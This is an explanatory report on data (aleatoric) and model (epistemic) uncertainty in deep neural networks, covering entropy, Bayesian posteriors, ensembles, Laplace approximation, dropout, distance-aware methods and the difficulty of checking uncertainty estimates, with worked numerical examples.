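# Data uncertainty and model uncertainty in deep neural networks, and the difficulty of checking estimates of them

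## What a neural network predicts and the two reasons it can be unsure

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far each of a model's predictions may be wrong. Researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a deep neural network's prediction into two parts. *Data uncertainty*, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread of outcomes that remains for a given input even when the correct probabilities are known. *Model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about those probabilities, and it arises from limited training data, an unsuitable model or imperfect training. *Total uncertainty* is usually taken as the sum of the two. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) traces the older names, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice,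 and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

### Outputs, losses and entropy

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. A *classifier* maps an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A *regression network* maps an input to a quantity, such as the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. Developers fit the weights to *training data*, which consists of inputs paired with labels or measured values. They hold back other pairs as *test data* to see how well the network does on inputs that weren't used for fitting.

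A classifier's second-to-last step produces a score for each class. The *softmax* function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become 0.88 and 0.12. A regression network can similarly produce two numbers, a best guess and a standard deviation around it.

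These outputs estimate the *true label distribution*, p*(y|x), which gives the actual probability of each outcome y given the input x. The probability is rarely all on one outcome, because cameras lose detail and labelers make mistakes, so the same x can have more than one y. Nobody observes p*(y|x) directly, and a dataset normally contains only one label drawn from it for each input.

Developers fit the weights using a *loss*, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. For the output above, the loss is about 0.13 if the label is "cat" and about 2.1 if it is "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over the training data is low, but that average is only an estimate of the expected loss on inputs in general. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric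 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the model with the lowest average loss on the training data is normally not the one with the lowest expected loss, which is one reason to doubt a trained network's predictions.

The standard way to express the spread of a set of probabilities as one number is *entropy*:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The sum is over the classes. A fair coin has an entropy of −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The entropy is 0.53 bits for the cat-and-dog output of 0.88 and 0.12, and 3.3 bits for ten equally likely classes.

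### A blurred scan and an unfamiliar animal

Suppose a hospital's network, trained on a very large number of similar scans, receives a blurred one. Of ten specialists who look at it, five see a tumour and five see harmless tissue. The network may then be exactly right to give each class a probability of one half, because the image lacks the detail needed to decide between them. This is called data uncertainty, and a larger training set of equally blurred scans would not reduce it.

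Suppose that a network trained only on photographs of cats and dogs receives a sharp picture of a tapir. The picture is clear enough for a zoologist to identify the animal immediately, but the network has no class for tapirs, and its training examples gave it no basis for an answer. This is model uncertainty, and training the network on photographs of tapirs with their own class would remove it.

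Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two questions, whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would tell them what the word means, but it wouldn't help them predict the coin flip.

The softmax output for the tapir usually favors one class instead of coming out near one half. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) discusses a cat-and-dog network that receives a picture of a bird. The bird's features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" worse, and the network then puts most of the probability on "cat". Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so poor evidence for every class can produce the same output as fair evidence for one.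 For example, scores of −5 and −7 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 2 and 0.

The same thing happens in regression. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, fits a model to points from a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range, the predictions diverge from the curve. This model also estimates its uncertainty, and the uncertainty band around its predictions widens where the training points stop, as it should.

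### One integral with two factors

To represent doubt about the weights, one can keep a probability distribution over all possible settings of them, in place of a single setting. Write θ for the weights and D for the training data. The *prior*, p(θ), is the distribution before anyone has looked at the data; a common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then combines it with the likelihood p(D|θ), the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels:

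p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over networks that remains once the data are in. (The likelihood is also what lies behind the logarithmic loss: to minimise that loss is to look for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.) The prediction for a new input averages the outputs of all these networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

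p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Gawlikowski and colleagues associate the first factor in this integral, p(y|x, θ), with data uncertainty and the second, p(θ|D), with model uncertainty. The first factor gives the label probabilities from one particular network, and the second gives the plausibility of each network given the training data. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), the posterior concentrates and the model uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data. The spread within the first factor remains.

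Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so developers often use an *ensemble* instead. They train several networks separately on the same task, starting each from different random weights, and average their outputs. In an ensemble of four, all the networks might output one half for the blurred scan, while for the tapir two might give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the other two 0.05. The average is one half in both cases, with an entropy of one bit. Only the separate outputs show that the four predictions agree for the scan and differ for the tapir.

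So the averaged prediction alone can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Senge, Bösner and colleagues illustrated this in *Reliable Classification* in 2014 with two coins. One is known to be fair, while nothing is known about the other, so every bias is equally plausible. Averaging over the possible biases gives a probability of one half for heads in both cases, and the ignorance about the second coin has been "averaged out", as they put it.

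### Where the uncertainty comes from

The integral takes the training data and the form of the network as given. Gawlikowski and colleagues go further back and follow the whole process, from a situation in the world to a finished prediction. They find five main sources of uncertainty along the way:

1. Variability in the real world. Light, weather and the look of objects change, and plants after rain look different from plants after a drought. New situations may therefore differ from those in the training data.
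2. Error and noise in measurement. A sensor may be noisy or its resolution too low, and a person may attach the wrong label.
3. Errors in the model structure, such as a number of weights that suits the problem badly.
4. Errors in the training procedure. The order of the examples and the random starting weights both affect the outcome, so two training runs will hardly ever end with the same network.
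5. Unknown data, meaning inputs that belong to a different task altogether, like the bird shown to the cat-and-dog network.

They assign the second source, measurement error, to data uncertainty and the other four to model uncertainty. They count uncertainty as model uncertainty if a better architecture, better training or a better training set could in theory reduce it.

This list is useful, but the division between data and model uncertainty is less firm than it appears. Gawlikowski and colleagues note that wrong labels, which count as measurement error, also enter the training data and shift the weights. One mistake can therefore add to both kinds of uncertainty. Low resolution counts as data uncertainty, even though a better camera would solve the problem. That classification makes sense only if we hold the measuring equipment fixed and ask what a better network could do with the same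 images.

In this report, "model uncertainty" covers two kinds of epistemic uncertainty that Hüllermeier and Waegeman name separately. They use "model uncertainty" only for doubt about the right type of model, and "approximation uncertainty" for the doubt that comes from having too little data to find the best model of that type.

### From risk analysis to deep learning

The distinction is older than its use in machine learning. Engineers and risk analysts needed it for questions such as whether a nuclear waste store would stay sealed. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* concerns one such store, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. The analysts there separated the disruptions that might occur at the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years from their own uncertainty about many of the numbers used in the calculation. Hora published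 a paper on the two kinds of uncertainty in 1996, and later writers on machine learning often cite it as a starting point.

The other usual reference is Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), which defines the terms by what the modeller can do. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. Under this definition, the same uncertainty can move from one category to the other. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until somebody measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict the landing better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg accept this consequence for neural networks and call the split a modelling convention that depends on the chosen model class and input features.

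Senge and colleagues were among the first to bring the distinction between data and model uncertainty into machine learning. They built a classifier that gave a degree of each with its prediction, and tried it on records of patients with chest pain. The distinction became widely used a few years later, after Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis and especially *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), whose networks estimated both kinds of uncertainty for every pixel of an image.

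Kendall and Gal also tested how the two estimates respond to more training data and to unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to judge depth from photographs, using a quarter, then half, then all of a training set called Make3D. The average epistemic variance on the test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance barely changed, at 0.506, 0.521 and 0.485. When they gave the fully trained network indoor photographs from another dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance stayed low, at 0.461. They concluded that only epistemic uncertainty falls with more data and rises with unfamiliar inputs.

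Their second task, labelling each pixel of a street scene as road, building and so on, fits the last part of that conclusion less well. The network's average aleatoric entropy was 0.264 on indoor photographs, against 0.111 on street scenes. Indoor scenes may really be harder to label from the image alone, or the network's unfamiliarity with them may have raised its aleatoric estimate, when it should affect only the epistemic one. The experiment cannot settle which, because nobody knows the correct figure. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) list the claim about unfamiliar inputs among several misleading ones in this literature, and argue more broadly that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities.

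### What the split is for

The distinction between data and model uncertainty may not matter if a decision has to be made at once. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument that someone who must bet immediately on heads or tails needs only the averaged probability, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Total uncertainty is also enough for the simplest safety measure, in which the network abstains whenever its uncertainty is high and a person takes over.

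Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful when a decision can wait, because they call for different remedies. Senge and colleagues observe that a doctor who knows his doubt comes from a gap in his own knowledge may consult the literature or ask a colleague first. Asking an expert works for the tapir, and so does collecting and labelling more pictures. With the blurred scan, a second opinion may only reproduce the specialists' disagreement, and labelling more blurred scans would largely waste money, so it makes more sense to get a sharper scan or a different test. The same reasoning guides *active learning*, in which an algorithm selects the examples that people should label next. If the algorithm treated data uncertainty as model uncertainty, it would keep selecting hopelessly blurred images.

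All of this depends on the two estimates being right. A normal dataset records a label for each input but no *ground-truth uncertainty*, the correct value of either kind of uncertainty. Testing an estimate therefore requires finding a substitute for that value and deciding how much agreement with the substitute proves.

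## Data uncertainty: noise that the recorded inputs cannot explain

Checking an estimate of data uncertainty requires knowing which quantity it should match. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines the data uncertainty at an input x as Var(Y|x), the variance of the outcome under the true label distribution p*(y|x). This definition does not involve a network. If the outcome is a class, the entropy of p*(y|x) replaces the variance. The paper counts all other uncertainty in a prediction as epistemic.

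Data uncertainty in this sense is defined in terms of the recorded inputs x, so changing which inputs are recorded can reduce it, but improving the network cannot.

### A die with and without measurements

Gruber and colleagues use a fair die where Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a coin. If nobody records anything about the throw, the entropy of the outcome is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and all of it is data uncertainty. If somebody could measure the die's starting position and its whole motion, the entropy would be zero. Only the recorded input x differs between the two cases.

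Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap given one feature of each example but separate completely given two. They also note that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so the extra feature lowers data uncertainty but raises model uncertainty. A network that received the die's motion would still have to learn from examples how dice tumble.

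Although Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen make the category depend on the model, they warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misclassifies it may overlook this. For example, all throws of a possibly loaded die share the same unknown bias, so a run of sixes makes another six more likely. Someone who treats the uncertainty about the bias as independent noise in each throw will underestimate the chance of a long run.

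ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* also gives a rival definition, which equates data uncertainty with the error that remains for the best model of the chosen type, given unlimited data. If a developer fits straight lines to a curved relationship, the misfit counts as data uncertainty under this definition but as model uncertainty under Gruber and colleagues' definition. Theirs is more useful for checking estimates because the correct value stays the same when the developer switches networks.

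### Blur, missing variables and wrong labels

Much of the data uncertainty in practice comes from something that would have helped the prediction but that nobody recorded. Write w for it. The variance then splits into two terms:

Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x, w)] + Var(E[Y|x, w])

The outer average and variance are taken over the possible values of w given x. The first term is the noise that would remain if w were known, and the second is the part of the noise that w would explain.

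For sensor noise, w is the scene and x is the imperfect picture of it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a smartphone photo taken in low light, in which some pixels are wrong. In the blurred scan example, the label is 1 for a tumour and 0 for harmless tissue. If a sharp scan would settle the question, the first term is zero. The second is 0.25, the variance of a label equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the blur accounts for all the data uncertainty.

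A missing variable can also hide differences in noise. Suppose that measurements come equally often from two instruments, both right on average, with noise variances of 1 and 7. If the instrument isn't recorded, Var(Y|x) is 4, which is correct given x but too high for one instrument and too low for the other. Gruber and colleagues show that this can happen even when the missing variable has no effect on the average outcome. Ordinary training would probably ignore such a variable if it were available, because it doesn't improve the best guess.

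Wrong labels raise the question of what y is. For two classes, 0 and 1, Gruber and colleagues derive

P(recorded 1|x) = P(true 1|x) + P(recorded 1, true 0|x) − P(recorded 0, true 1|x)

Suppose annotators sort pictures into two classes and mislabel one in ten at random, whichever class it belongs to. A picture that certainly shows class 1 then has a 0.9 probability of being labelled class 1, so its label has 0.47 bits of entropy instead of zero. If the true probability of class 1 is 0.9, the probability of that label is 0.9 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.82. Collecting more labels of the same quality will not correct either figure.

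Gruber and colleagues treat this bias as model uncertainty, whereas Gawlikowski and colleagues list false labels among the causes of data uncertainty. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different outcomes. The 0.47 bits are real data uncertainty if the network should predict what annotators will write, but they are an error if it should predict the true class.

Some images don't have a correct label. For example, people disagree about whether a street at dusk belongs under "evening" or "night". The true label distribution can then only mean the distribution of answers from some group of people, and their disagreement is the data uncertainty.

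### How a classifier learns the probabilities

A network never sees p*(y|x), yet the usual loss can lead it there. Suppose the network outputs probabilities q for an input whose labels follow p*. Its expected logarithmic loss, called *cross-entropy*, is

−Σₖ p*ₖ log₂ qₖ = H(p*) + Σₖ p*ₖ log₂(p*ₖ / qₖ)

The last sum is zero if q equals p* and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest only at the true distribution. A loss with this property is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. For example, if "cat" has a true probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, an output of 0.7 for "cat" has an expected loss of 0.88 bits. An output of 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 bit, and an overconfident 0.9 has 1.10 bits. The minimum of 0.88 bits is the entropy of p* and therefore the data uncertainty.

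This result concerns averages over many labels for the same input, but a dataset usually has only one label per input. A network can still learn the 0.7 if it gives similar pictures similar outputs. For example, if 70 of 100 similar pictures are labeled "cat" and the network gives all of them the same output, the average loss is lowest when that output is 0.7.

A large network has enough weights to fit each recorded label separately, and the training loss keeps falling as the probability of each one approaches 1. The network then becomes overconfident. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) attributes overconfidence to standard training on ambiguous examples with a single label each, and Gawlikowski and colleagues report that deeper networks tend to put too much probability on their top class.

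*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 20 networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random labels in place of the real ones. The networks learned the training labels almost perfectly. On new photographs, they became increasingly confident and disagreed more strongly with one another, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The correct probabilities are known in this case, which is rare. Because the labels were drawn evenly at random, every class has a probability of one tenth for every photograph. The data uncertainty is therefore 3.3 bits for each photograph, and any confident output is wrong.

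### Learning a variance

In regression, the usual approach is to have the network output a mean μ and a variance v for each input, and to treat the outcome as a draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The negative logarithm of the likelihood, leaving out a constant, is

L = ½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v)

The first term grows with the variance. The second penalises the error y − μ, and does so more heavily when the variance is small. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) gives the derivative with respect to the variance:

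∂L/∂v = (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²)

If one averages this over the outcomes at x, it is negative for small v, positive for large v, and zero at

v = E[(y − μ)² | x]

The best variance is therefore the mean squared residual around the network's own prediction. Write μ* and σ*² for the true mean and variance. The residual y − μ is the sum of the noise, y − μ*, and the network's error, μ* − μ. The noise averages to zero, so squaring the sum and averaging gives

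v = σ*² + (μ* − μ)²

Now suppose that the true noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2. The learned variance is then 1 + 2² = 5. This is the correct expected squared error for the prediction, but it is five times the true data uncertainty because it includes the error in the predicted mean.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this happening with an ensemble on artificial data. The true curve oscillates rapidly for x below 0.4 and is smooth above that. The noise variance is x⁴, which is very small below 0.4 and becomes large above it. Regularisation (restrictions on the weights that favour simpler fits) kept the networks from fitting the oscillations, and their estimates of the noise there were substantial, although the true variance at x = 0.2, for instance, is only 0.0016. The networks' predictions were also close to one another, so the measure of model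 uncertainty stayed low where the predictions were wrong.

The learned variance is too high where the mean underfits the data, but the same loss can also make it too low where the mean overfits. A network large enough to pass through every training point has no residuals, so the best variance on the training data is zero, however noisy the data are.

### Training faults and their remedies

Learning the mean and variance together can also leave the mean poorly fitted. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/v, so a large predicted variance shrinks the corrections to the mean. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a vicious circle that can follow, in which the network fits some region badly at first and raises the variance there, which weakens the corrections that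 would improve the fit.

They demonstrated this on a sine curve, 0.4 sin(2πx), with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Ordinary squared-error training found the best fit in 100,000 updates, but after ten million updates their network had still not fitted part of the curve. This happened because errors in a badly fitted stretch count about 800 times less than equal errors in a well-fitted one. A flat line through the middle of the wave has a mean squared error of about 0.08, while the noise variance is 0.0001.

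Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each example's loss by v^β, which training treats as a constant. Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same updates as squared-error training. They recommended 0.5 as a starting point. On a task of predicting how an object slides when pushed, this reduced the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The original loss had led the network to treat some examples as noise, but these were the most important ones because they captured the physical interactions.

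*CAAL* (2026) reviews several other remedies, including replacing the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution and preventing the variance loss from changing the part of the network that predicts the mean. Another remedy is to have the network output the mean divided by the variance, together with the negative inverse variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses this method to make training more stable, but *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that it can reduce accuracy when the data have no noise.

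More recent results suggest that the vicious circle may matter less than researchers thought. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, compared the original loss and several remedies on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data. Most worked well if training continued until the mean had converged and the variances were then rescaled by a single constant fitted on held-out data. Without the rescaling, the variances shrank almost to zero, though they often still ranked the inputs correctly. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training too soon, at the point where the likelihood on validation data was best but the mean was still poor.

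Their own method trains a network to predict only the mean, freezes it, and then fits the variance on held-out data as a simple function of the network's intermediate layers. Using only the last layer would be risky, since a network trained for the mean may have discarded the information needed to predict the noise. The method usually matched or beat the others. On predicting age from a face, its average loss was 3.25, against 3.32 for the best competitor, but on Californian house prices the β-weighted loss did better, at 0.434 against 0.519.

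Held-out data prevent the variance from collapsing, but they can't separate noise from error in the mean. If the mean is also off by 2 on new examples, the fitted variance is still 5. Jordahn and colleagues acknowledge that learning a variance attributes the whole residual to data uncertainty. Their lower losses therefore show that the variances describe the size of the errors better, but the estimate of the noise could still be wrong.

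### Measures for a single predicted distribution

There are several ways to reduce the spread of a network's output distribution to one number. For a classifier, the simplest is the *maximum probability*, where a low value means high uncertainty. It ignores how the rest of the probability is divided, so outputs of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both score 0.5, although their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits. The maximum is enough if the only question is whether the top answer is right, but entropy is better if all the classes matter. With an ensemble, developers usually average the members' entropies.

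For regression, the network's predicted variance is already such a measure, in squared units of the outcome. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives an interval, which is easier to read. A bell curve has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the true noise variance of 1 in the example above gives an interval 3.9 units wide, and the learned variance of 5 gives one 8.8 units wide.

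Interval width can also include doubt about the model. Gruber and colleagues give the standard prediction interval for a linear regression, whose half-width is proportional to

σ̂ √(1 + h)

Here σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The 1 stands for data uncertainty, and h stands for uncertainty in the fitted line, which is greater when the training data constrain the line less at this input. Gruber and colleagues point out that the total does not split into a sum of the two, even in such a simple model. With h = 0.21, for example, the interval is 10% wider than noise alone would make it. The variances add, as σ̂² + σ̂²h, but the second term also contains the noise variance, because noisier data leave the line less certain.

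## Model uncertainty: what the training data leave undecided

In the linear-regression interval, the term h stood for doubt about the fitted line. A neural network's prediction is subject to the same kind of doubt, but there is no short formula for its size. Researchers usually represent model uncertainty with a *second-order distribution*, which assigns a probability to each label distribution that might be the true one. With two classes, a label distribution is a single number, the probability of the first class, so the second-order distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1.

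### Three throws of a coin, and three hundred

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability q, and the prior treats all values of q as equally plausible. After k heads in n throws, Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Its mean m and its variance are

m = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Var(q) = m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

Two heads in three throws give a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.2, so the coin could easily be fair. With 200 heads in 300 throws, the mean is 0.67 and the variance is about 0.0007. A fair coin's probability of heads, 0.5, is then six standard deviations below the mean.

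If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the data uncertainty is the variance of a single throw, q(1 − q). Its average over the posterior is 0.20 after three throws and 0.22 after 300. Increasing the number of throws a hundredfold cut the model uncertainty by a factor of more than fifty but hardly changed the estimate of the data uncertainty.

### What a posterior leaves out

The figure of 0.0007 depends on assumptions, and if these are false, the throws may not show it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what happens if somebody may swap the coin, or if a new rule makes some throws invalid. The posterior covers only coins with one fixed q and two outcomes, so the posterior variance doesn't account for either possibility.

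A posterior over a network's weights covers the uncertainty that comes from having too few data, because many settings of the weights fit a small training set about equally well. But it covers only the functions that one chosen network can represent, and the true function may not be among them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with two classes of points, where every straight boundary that separates the classes gives a new point the same label. When curved boundaries are also allowed, the candidates disagree about that point. Allowing only straight boundaries therefore lowers the uncertainty about the point's label, whether or not the true boundary is straight.

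They consider this a minor problem for deep networks, which can approximate almost any function. Jiménez and colleagues reply that training is also imperfect, because regularisation and a finite training set can shift the average prediction away from the truth even if the network could represent the truth exactly. This happened with their oscillating curve. They call this error *estimation bias*, and a second-order distribution can't include it without access to the true label distribution.

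The remaining part of model uncertainty concerns inputs unlike any in the training data. A posterior over networks can represent some of this uncertainty, because networks that agree on the training data may disagree elsewhere. How much they disagree depends largely on the prior and the architecture. None of the networks can classify the tapir correctly, because none has a class for it.

### Drawing networks from the posterior

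*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* draws sample networks from the posterior by simulating a sliding particle. The particle's position represents a setting of the weights, and the height of the ground is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, so plausible networks lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. It then accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with probabilities that correct for the error from using finite steps. After enough repetitions, the share of samples in each region approximates that region's posterior probability.

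Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled from the posterior over the weights of a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains and kept 240 samples from each. The total computation, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips, equalled more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They intended the method for studying the posterior, not for practical use.

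For some test images, a chain moved back and forth between networks that gave the true label a probability near 1 and networks that gave it one near 0. The ensemble members differed in a similar way on the tapir.

The spread of these samples is a good measure of model uncertainty if the chains have run long enough and if the prior and the model class suit the problem. More computation can help only with the first condition. On corrupted versions of the test images, Izmailov and colleagues' samples predicted worse than an ordinary ensemble and, under heavy corruption, worse than a single ordinary network. A plausible reason is that the training data only weakly constrain predictions on such images, so the prior has more influence.

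### A bell curve around one network

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already been through ordinary training. Write L(θ) for the training loss, including a penalty on large weights that plays the part of the prior. The posterior is then proportional to e^(−L(θ)). At the trained weights θ̂ the slope of the loss is zero, so close to them

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

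Here H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂. Putting this expression into e^(−L(θ)) gives a bell curve, or Gaussian, whose covariance is the inverse Hessian:

p(θ|D) ≈ N(θ̂, H⁻¹)

The variance is large in directions where the loss is flat and small in directions where it curves steeply, because even a small change to the weights along those steep directions would make the fit much worse.

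For the coin, the peak of the posterior is at q = 2/3 in both cases. The second derivative there is 13.5 after three throws and 1,350 after 300, so the approximate variances are 0.074 and 0.00074. The variance for 300 throws is almost exact, but the one for three throws is nearly twice the correct value of 0.04. The bell curve for three throws also puts about 12% of its probability on impossible values of q, below 0 or above 1. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) describes the same fault in networks, where the bell curve can put probability on weights that are very unlikely under the true posterior.

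To get from weights to predictions, developers often treat the output as a linear function of the weights near θ̂. The model uncertainty of the output is then

J(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ J(x)

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. In regression, adding the noise variance σ² gives the total.

The main computational burden is the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways of shrinking it, such as keeping only its diagonal, building each layer's block from two much smaller matrices, or treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The last-layer version takes little computation, but Gillis and Trappenberg point out that it ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract. All these versions treat the posterior as a single bell-shaped distribution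 around the weights that training happened to find.

### Random masks

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network at each step to reduce overfitting. Developers normally turn it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets training with dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. Under this interpretation, one can estimate model uncertainty by leaving dropout on, running the same input through the network many times with different units switched off each time, and measuring the spread of the outputs. The method needs no extra training, but each prediction takes many passes instead of one.

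The dropout rate, the probability of switching off a unit, has a large effect on the result. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes minimising the negative log-likelihood on validation data as the usual way to set it. Suppose a unit adds 1 to the output, and the network drops it half the time and doubles it otherwise to keep the average the same. Its contribution is then 0 or 2, with a variance of 1, however many examples were used in training. More data can reduce this spread only by changing the weights or the chosen rate. Kendall and Gal used dropout in their depth networks, and the epistemic variance did fall as they added data.

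The spread of predictions across random dropout masks counts as model uncertainty only if the masks approximate the posterior reasonably well. Gillis and Trappenberg give two reasons to doubt that they do. First, the dropout rate sets both the strength of the regularisation and the size of the uncertainty, though the best rate for each may differ. Second, the networks the masks produce stay close to one another, so dropout tends to underestimate model uncertainty far from the training data.

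### Separate training runs

The loss of a large network has many valleys, and networks that start from different random weights usually end up in different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg use this to explain why deep ensembles often do better than dropout and similar approximations, which explore only one valley. Ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as a single one.

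An ensemble's disagreement measures model uncertainty if random starts scatter the networks about as widely as the posterior would. To show what this leaves out, Jiménez and colleagues split the variance of a prediction ŷ in two:

Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_γ(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ])

Here γ stands for the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and D ranges over all the training sets that might have been collected. The members of an ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement reflects only the first term.

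In the extreme case of the coin, training runs that fit q to the three throws from different starting values all end at 2/3, so the ensemble has a variance of zero. One remedy is to train each run on its own random resample of the data, which would give a variance of 0.074 for the coin. Jiménez and colleagues found that the resulting estimates were still too low for neural networks. Another remedy, *anchored ensembling*, pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior, so that the networks also differ where the data don't constrain them.

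### Distance from the training data

A single network can also estimate model uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), uncertainty in the classic approach depends mainly on the input's distance from the boundary between the classes. A network trained on cats and dogs may therefore be confident about a tapir that lies far from the boundary between them, even though the tapir is also far from every cat and dog in the training set.

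*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, to correct this. SNGP replaces the output layer with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that give similar outputs for nearby inputs. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training point and a prior variance of 1, the variance at distance d from that point is

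1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the training point's influence fades with distance. The variance is zero at the point, 0.63 at a distance of one length scale and 0.98 at two. An exact Gaussian process would take too much computation for a large training set, so SNGP approximates it with a linear model on random features and applies the Laplace approximation to that model.

These distances are between representations in the last hidden layer, and an ordinary network may map a tapir and a cat to almost the same place. *Spectral normalisation* limits how much each layer stretches its input. This helps keep different inputs apart in a residual network, where each block adds a correction to its input. If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor of c, with c below 1, the distance between two inputs after the block is between 1 − c and 1 + c times what it was before.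 With c = 0.5, each block preserves at least half the distance between two inputs, but over ten blocks the guaranteed minimum falls to about a thousandth of the original distance.

SNGP takes little more computation than a single ordinary pass. Its variance counts as model uncertainty if distance in the hidden layer reflects how little the training data determine the answer. This may not hold, because a simple pattern may continue reliably far beyond the data, and a small detail may change the correct label of an input close to them. SNGP also uses only one setting of the hidden layers' weights, so it leaves out the possibility that other representations would have fitted the data equally well. *Dirichlet networks* also need only one pass, and they directly output the parameters of a second-order distribution.

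### Different weights, same function

Most of these methods put a distribution on the weights, but model uncertainty concerns the label probabilities, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same probabilities. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses another source of such freedom in networks that have more units than they need. For example, if a hidden unit computes max(0, 2x) and the output layer multiplies it by 2, the output is 4x for positive x. Two units can produce the same output if the first has input and output weights of 1.2 and the second has input and output weights of 1.6, because 1.44x + 2.56x = 4x. The squared weights add up to 8 in both networks, so a Gaussian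 prior gives both the same density.

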